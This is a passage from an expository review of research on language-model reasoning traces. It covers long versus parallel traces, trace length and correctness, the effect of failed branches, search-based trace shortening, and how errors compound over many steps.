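| Begin with "Alright", then insert "Wait" | 0.3% |

Every rule in the table made the model worse. With the rule based on the five most likely tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL model used the word about as often and still did well. A new section after a formula is often the next step in the reasoning, and forcing a pause there can interrupt reasoning that was going well.

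A well-placed "Wait" doesn't always correct a mistake. In one AIME problem, the corners of a rhombus lie on a hyperbola and its diagonals cross at the origin. A hybrid response placed the diagonals along the axes, and the RL model then supplied "Wait". The response continued with the question of whether the diagonals had to lie there. They don't, but the response kept the assumption and gave the answer 959 instead of 480.

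## Whether one long trace does more than many short ones

A model limited to 8,000 tokens on a problem can write one trace of that length, or write eight separate traces of 1,000 tokens and combine their answers. Both plans process the same number of tokens, but only the long trace lets step 5,000 use the result of step 4,999. If only total processing mattered, the two plans would do about equally well, but the long trace should do better if the problem needs a long chain of dependent steps.

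The result also depends on how the software combines the short traces. A majority vote works without checking answers, but it helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. A checker, such as a set of tests for a program, can pick out a single correct attempt among many failures. Pass@k in effect assumes a perfect checker, so it measures the best result the short traces could give.

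### The graph-connectivity task

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built a task to show how large the advantage of a long trace can be. The model gets a list of links between numbered points, which form two separate networks of the same shape. Given a starting point and two candidate endpoints, it has to say which endpoint is in the same network as the start. Guessing succeeds half the time. The numbering and the order of the links are random, so the model can't use them as clues.

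They prove that a single trace can solve every problem of this kind if its length can grow as some power of the network's size. A majority vote over traces of a fixed length can't, even if the number of traces grows as a power of the network's size. For infinitely many sizes, there is a network on which the vote does barely better than a coin toss. The proof relies on a fixed-length trace staying within TC0. Voting adds no power because it is a single MAJORITY gate, which TC0 circuits already have. The result assumes, as theorists commonly do, that TC0 circuits can't decide connectivity in general.

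Traces of a fixed length are an extreme case. To cover longer ones, the researchers assume that a model can explore a network only by naming a point and learning its neighbours, and that the length of the trace limits how many times it can do this. This is a simplification, because the whole network is in the prompt and a model with enough layers can look several links ahead.

The simplest network consists of two separate paths of L points each. A solver that starts at one end and follows the links needs at most L − 1 queries. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, because there is always a place, at the same distance along both paths, where it has looked at neither. Swapping the far ends of the paths at that place would reverse the answer without changing anything the solver has seen. Each short trace is therefore no better than a coin toss, and taking a vote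 among many of them doesn't improve accuracy.

The other kind of network, the bridge graph, is a chain of junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other, and the solver can't tell which is shorter without following them. If the chain has d stages and each short route has length l, the shortest path through it has length l × d. A solver with somewhat more than 2 × l × d queries almost always succeeds when d is large. With somewhat fewer than 1.5 × l × d, its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows, even though it has more queries than the shortest path requires.

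### What the trained models did

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer models from scratch on bridge graphs with up to five stages, in which each junction also had a dead end. The models learned from different traces but trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows how often they wrote a valid route through a five-stage network.

| Traces in the training data | Valid route found |
| --- | --- |
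| The shortest route | 0.0% |
| The route a search found, without its wrong turns | 11.2% |
| The whole search, including wrong turns | 100% |

The models trained on shortest routes hadn't learned to look ahead. At the first junction there are three ways to go. At each later one there are four, because the other route back to the previous junction looks just as new as the routes forward. A model that picks at random stays on the shortest route with probability

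1 / (3 × 4^(d − 1))

and the models' measured success followed this formula. For five stages it gives one in 768. Suppose that an attempt which fails to find the route tosses a coin between the two endpoints. With a checker that recognises a valid route, it takes about 310 attempts to reach an accuracy of two-thirds. With a majority vote it takes about 110,000, because the vote has to detect a majority of 50.07%. A model trained on whole searches needs one attempt.

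The researchers then further trained the models that had learned from routes without wrong turns, using the models' own successful traces, a simple form of RL. On three-stage networks, the share of valid routes rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds. The traces grew longer, and the models increasingly backtracked, though none of their original training examples had shown backtracking. Here RL improved accuracy by making the models write out a longer but easier procedure.

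Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a two-stage network. They needed about 1,000 tokens before they did noticeably better than chance, and below that point extra votes barely helped. They spent many of those tokens describing their general approach, so a model that skipped this might have needed fewer.

*Let Me Think!* is inconsistent about whether to add length or more traces once traces are long enough. Its results section reports that, for the small trained models, lengthening the trace always beat adding more traces at the same total number of tokens. Its discussion says that adding parallel traces works better past some length, because further lengthening brings diminishing returns. The second claim is plausible wherever single traces are already right well over half the time, since a vote then removes most of the remaining errors.

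Bridge graphs require both search and serial computation. If an arrow at every junction pointed along the short route, the models with short traces could succeed every time. The exponential penalty therefore comes from guessing at junctions without a long enough trace to recover from a wrong turn, and it reflects poor search as much as too little serial computation. The two plain paths have no junctions, so a solver that starts at one end has no choices to make. They give cleaner evidence that dependent steps matter in themselves. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that reasoning models needed a minimum trace length there too, and that voting was ineffective below it.

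### Equal budgets on ordinary benchmarks

Graph connectivity is a task chosen to favour long traces. On ordinary benchmarks the results go both ways.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave five open models equal token budgets on three reasoning benchmarks. Attempts that built on earlier attempts beat a vote over independent ones in 95.6% of configurations. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), however, reports that a vote over independent attempts did better on AIME 2025 for Qwen3-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a 14B model distilled from R1.

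In both studies, the sequential option is a series of attempts that can each draw on earlier ones, not one unbroken trace. Such a series can lose much of what makes a long trace useful, because software often shortens or deletes the earlier reasoning and passes on little more than the answers. AIME also suits voting unusually well, because correct attempts all end in the same whole number, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

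Programming allows a different comparison because two correct programs rarely match word for word. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained with RL solved about 34% of competitive programming problems with a single response of some 60,000 tokens. With 160,000 tokens, repeatedly checking and revising one solution raised this to about 49%, while generating solutions in parallel raised it to about 45%. Revision did better at every budget until its gains levelled off. Running several chains of revision in parallel then brought further gains and was the best use of a very large budget.

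*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares one attempt with reasoning to eight attempts without it, and measures time and energy instead of tokens.

| Programming benchmark | More accurate option | Time and energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ | One with reasoning, by at most 0.2 points | Eight without used about 2.3 times less |
| HumanEval+ | One with reasoning, by 1.3 points | One with reasoning was 1.64 times as fast and used less energy |
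| LiveCodeBench | Eight without reasoning, by 1.3 points | Similar |

These small differences in accuracy suggest that for many short programs, a model can make up for the missing trace with a few more tries, if the results can be tested. Reasoning also made the tests more useful. On LiveCodeBench, the share of problems for which the model had written a correct program exceeded the share for which the visible tests selected one by 12.5 points without reasoning and 3.4 points with it.

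Longer traces have a clearer advantage on harder tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed amount of computation among several attempts on five benchmarks. Parallel attempts helped considerably on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and on HealthBench, which tests medical advice. They helped much less on the other three, which cover advanced mathematics, software repair and command-line tasks, and they were useful only once each attempt had enough computation to make progress.

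Newer models also gained less from parallel attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower pass@10 than pass@1. Adding attempts of equal length can't lower pass@k, so the ten attempts probably shared one budget, which left each too short. They did worse even though pass@10 counts a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. This is the best evidence from ordinary benchmarks that doing steps in sequence matters, as well as total computation, at least on difficult mathematics.

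Parallel attempts are also inefficient on problems a model rarely solves. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easier problems are solved, each additional success often takes exponentially more attempts.

### Shorter traces for the same question

A model's longer traces usually aren't its better ones, though one might expect them to be if long traces make more computation available. But models also write more on hard questions, so a fair comparison has to account for difficulty.

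Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared traces only with others for the same question. Ten reasoning models each wrote 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and each question in GPQA Diamond. The researchers subtracted each question's average length from the length of its traces, did the same for correctness, and tested whether the two differences were correlated. For most models on both tests, shorter traces were more often right. This pattern was most consistent on the harder mathematics problems, while results on the easy ones were mixed.

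This removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes errors. A model may write more because it is stuck, as the small maze models did. The 16 traces for most models also came from four different temperatures, which could affect both length and accuracy. When Wang and Reid also held the plan constant, the correlation for Qwen3-4B nearly disappeared. Long traces therefore probably do worse mostly because of their detours.

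Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting abandoned steps. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet diagram the steps in each trace and mark the abandoned ones. The *failed-step fraction* is the share of steps that were abandoned. In all ten models and on both tests, traces with a lower fraction were more likely to end in a correct answer. Length did not correlate with correctness as consistently.

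They also found that picking the one with the lowest fraction among 64 responses to each AIME 2025 problem raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. They call this causal evidence, but it shows only that the fraction predicts success, because choosing among finished traces doesn't change them.

Their editing experiment is a better test of cause. They took 240 traces that ended in a wrong answer, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, and cut each one just after a failed branch. The model then continued each trace eight times with the failed branch left in, eight times with it removed, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

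| Model and branch | Branch kept | Summary instead | Branch removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, even though the model had already abandoned that line of reasoning. The branch was still steering the continuation toward wrong answers, so deleting computation improved the result. For R1, replacing the branch with a summary worked nearly as well as deleting it, so the harm came mainly from the branch's full text and not from the information that the idea had failed. At the first failed branch, gpt-oss-120b gained very little from a summary, perhaps because even a brief mention of the idea continued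 to influence the model.

However, all the edited traces had ended in wrong answers, so their failed branches were more likely than average to have been harmful. A failed attempt can also help by ruling something out or producing a result the model uses later. To measure the average effect of failed branches, the researchers would have to remove them from successful traces too.

### Searching for a better path

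A shorter correct trace often exists even when the model doesn't write it. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Retro-Search*, looked for such traces by revising ones that had already ended correctly. They went through each trace, and wherever it changed course with a word like "wait" or "alternatively", they had a model try two continuations from that point. The model couldn't use such words in the next step, so it had to go on with the current thought or give an answer. If a continuation reached the right answer in fewer steps, it replaced the rest of the trace.

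They then trained models on the revised traces and compared them with models trained on the originals. Across five pairs of training sets and two sampling methods, training on the revised traces shortened responses by 4% to 23% in all ten comparisons. Accuracy rose in seven comparisons and fell in three, with changes between −1.6 and +3.8 points. The best 32B model's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 79.8% to 81.0%, and its responses were 14% shorter. Many changes of course were evidently unnecessary, but the search identified them using the answer key, which a model working on a new problem doesn't have.

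Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, tried to choose better directions as the model writes. They first had a larger model supply only the opening token of each step in a smaller model's trace. These tokens made up 2.9% of the text and raised average accuracy by 6.2%, much as the borrowed tokens did in the hybrids of base and RL models. When the researchers picked the opening words at random instead, average accuracy fell below that of ordinary sampling, though a few random combinations were both shorter and more accurate.

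The method pauses at the end of each step and scores a small set of words that could open the next one, such as "Wait", "So" and "Then". Each score is the sum of two estimates. One comes from a small component trained to imitate a larger model's preferences, and the other is a prediction of how much of the solution would be complete after that word. The method then samples a word, with higher-scoring words more likely to be chosen, and the model continues from there.

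| Model distilled from R1 | Change in average accuracy | Change in average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | +4.0 points | −22.3% |
| 7B | +3.5 points | −22.6% |

On the easy problems of GSM8K, the 1.5B model used half as many tokens and scored 2.4 points higher. This favours the steering view, since the models did better with less computation. The size of the gain is less certain. Every response was limited to 4,096 tokens, and the 7B model's ordinary responses to GPQA questions averaged 2,474, so some of them probably reached the limit before giving an answer. Shortening responses would then raise accuracy by letting more of them finish. The largest gain, 7.5 points, was also on a test of only 40 problems, so it amounts to three more correct answers.

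### How errors grow with the number of steps

A long trace allows many dependent steps, but the model still has to get them right. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measures how often models do. In its main task, the model receives a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and must give a series of swaps between neighbours that produces a target order. Any swap that puts two neighbours into their correct relative order brings the row one step closer to the target, so the model needs to do hardly any search, but it does need to keep an exact record of the row.

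GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. Across the twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps. The researchers propose that the chance of an error rises at each step, because the model's attention spreads over more and more text. If the error rate at step i is ε + g × i, the chance of m correct steps in a row is at most

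exp(−ε × m − g × m(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o they set ε to 0.02 and g to 0.001. The last column leaves out the growth.

| Steps | With a growing error rate | With a constant error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 77% | 82% |
| 30 | 34% | 55% |
| 50 | 10% | 37% |

The middle column matches the measurements closely, but the researchers chose the numbers to fit them. A statistical test on the individual puzzles is better evidence, and it rejected a constant error rate. The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. Attention spread out as traces got longer, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they didn't measure the rest independently.

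On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved between 17% and 42%. Giving them the minimum number of swaps added 4 to 7 points, and encouraging them to reason for longer added about one point. With access to a program that finds the solution, they solved 76% to 94%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct traces added 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the architecture limits performance and that more reasoning can't raise that limit.

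That claim goes further than the evidence from Guo and colleagues, who trained one small model, tested reasoning models only at medium effort, and included no model released after 2025. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a similar task, and these did well when they wrote out each arrangement, so the architecture doesn't prevent accurate tracking. Guo and colleagues also say that extended reasoning causes the failures, but they compared puzzles that need many steps with puzzles that need few, not long and short traces for the same puzzle. A model that answered a 30-swap puzzle immediately would probably do even worse.

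These measurements are therefore compatible with the theorems, which concern what some transformer could do with a trace. A model can have the depth that the theorems describe and still make mistakes in a long trace because it uses that depth poorly.

Earlier errors can also cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models carried out simple steps over many turns, and researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Models that answered without a trace then made more mistakes, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models that wrote a trace at each turn were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. A trace can apparently protect a model from mistakes in earlier turns, although Feng and colleagues found that it doesn't fully protect a model from failed branches in the trace itself.

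*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports another experiment in which models lost track of which round they were in when they had to keep count implicitly, but kept count correctly when they wrote out a counter at every step.

### Wrong turns in ChainSearch

In most traces, nobody can say exactly when the reasoning went wrong. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, designed ChainSearch, a version of the number game Countdown in which a program can check for this after every step. The model gets six numbers and combines them two at a time to reach a target. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model might multiply 6 by 75 to get 450, after which it can no longer reach the target. It then has to write "BACK" to restore the earlier numbers, and can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75 instead.

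The researchers first trained a 3-million-parameter model on random exploration that often didn't reach the target, then on about 800,000 traces of a guided search.

| Measure | After random exploration | After guided search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal arithmetic | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| Numbers updated correctly | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Correct final answer | 25.2% | 71.1% |

The second stage made individual steps only slightly more reliable but nearly tripled the number of correct answers, so most of the gain must have come from better choices of what to combine and when to go back. The remaining failures are harder to attribute, because either small errors or bad choices could alone produce a final score like this one. If a trace needs seven updates and gets each one right 95.2% of the time, it gets all seven right 71% of the time.

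Nwadike and colleagues also tested whether the model's activations indicated that the search was going wrong. Even early in the trace, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be correct. By the end, it ranked a successful trace above a failed one about 94% of the time.

They then tried to steer the model by adding the corresponding directions to its activations. In tests on 256 problems, the best settings corrected five wrong answers but made three or four right ones wrong, while another setting corrected three and made seven wrong. Intervening before every step changed more answers, but mainly for the worse. Unlike the steering vectors in the hybrid models, which triggered particular behaviours, a direction that only separates good traces from bad ones does not specify what the model should do next.
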